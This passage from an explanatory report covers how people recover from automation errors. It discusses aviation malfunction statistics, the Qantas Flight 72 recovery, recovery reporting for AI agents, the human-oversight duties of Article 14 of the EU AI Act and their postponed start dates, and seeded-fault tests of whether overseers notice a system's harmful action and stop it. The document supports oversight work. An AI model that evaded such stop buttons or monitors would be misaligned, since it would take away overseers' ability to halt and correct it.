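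Suppose that one flight in a million ends in an accident. By the group's percentages, 200,000 of every million flights would have a malfunction, and about one in every 1.3 million flights with a malfunction would end in an accident to which the malfunction contributed. Pilots do not deserve all the credit for this, because many malfunctions are minor and backup equipment handles others. The figures also cover all aircraft equipment, not just automation. But accident reports alone leave out the flights on which a malfunction did no harm.

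Sarter and colleagues make a similar complaint about accident statistics. Investigators work backwards from the accident and tend to find fault with what the pilots did or failed to do, but nobody systematically documents when and why pilots adapt successfully. Sarter and colleagues therefore examined accidents in which the crew had prevented a worse outcome.

One of these was Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 that twice pitched down without a command from the pilots. One of its three air data units was sending spikes in the angle-of-attack signal. The flight control software was supposed to ignore a spike by using a remembered value for 1.2 seconds, but its design did not account for another spike 1.2 seconds after the first. The pilots quickly regained the lost altitude each time. The captain concluded that his display was unreliable and used the first officer's. He flew by hand so he could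 respond faster if the nose dropped again.

This recovery is on record because the failure was serious enough to investigate. A crew that noticed a doubtful display early and switched to a good one before anything happened would have recovered better, but might have left no record.

Studying only rescued flights introduces a different bias, because analysts who know that a flight ended well may credit whatever the crew did, even if it made no difference. Sarter and colleagues partly address this by comparing accidents that began with the loss of both engines but ended very differently. They acknowledge that favourable conditions contributed to some of the successes. Such comparisons can suggest which actions helped, but they can't show how often the same actions would work.

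An organisation can start by writing a short report on each recovery that gives the error, the cue that revealed it, who noticed it, what they did and how much time was left. These reports would omit errors that nobody noticed and recoveries that people thought too ordinary to mention. Observers could find some of those ordinary recoveries by watching normal work. For AI agents, complete logs make recoveries easier to find, as the X-ray experiments showed. The public collections of AI incidents leave out most recoveries.

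### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the system must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, including to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
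- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the user acts on it, though there may be exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

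These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

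Article 14 covers detection, understanding and correction, but does not specify a performance test. It does not say what share of errors people must catch, how quickly they must respond or how many trials a provider must run. It requires the system to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not require evidence that overseers succeed. A provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning in the manual, but a warning alone may not change what experienced operators do.

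A provider that wants evidence of effective oversight can run seeded-fault tests. To test the stop button, for example, it could have the system begin a harmful action in a safe test environment, without telling the overseer when. The tester would record whether the overseer noticed, how long they took to press the button, what the system did before it halted, and whether it left anything half-finished.
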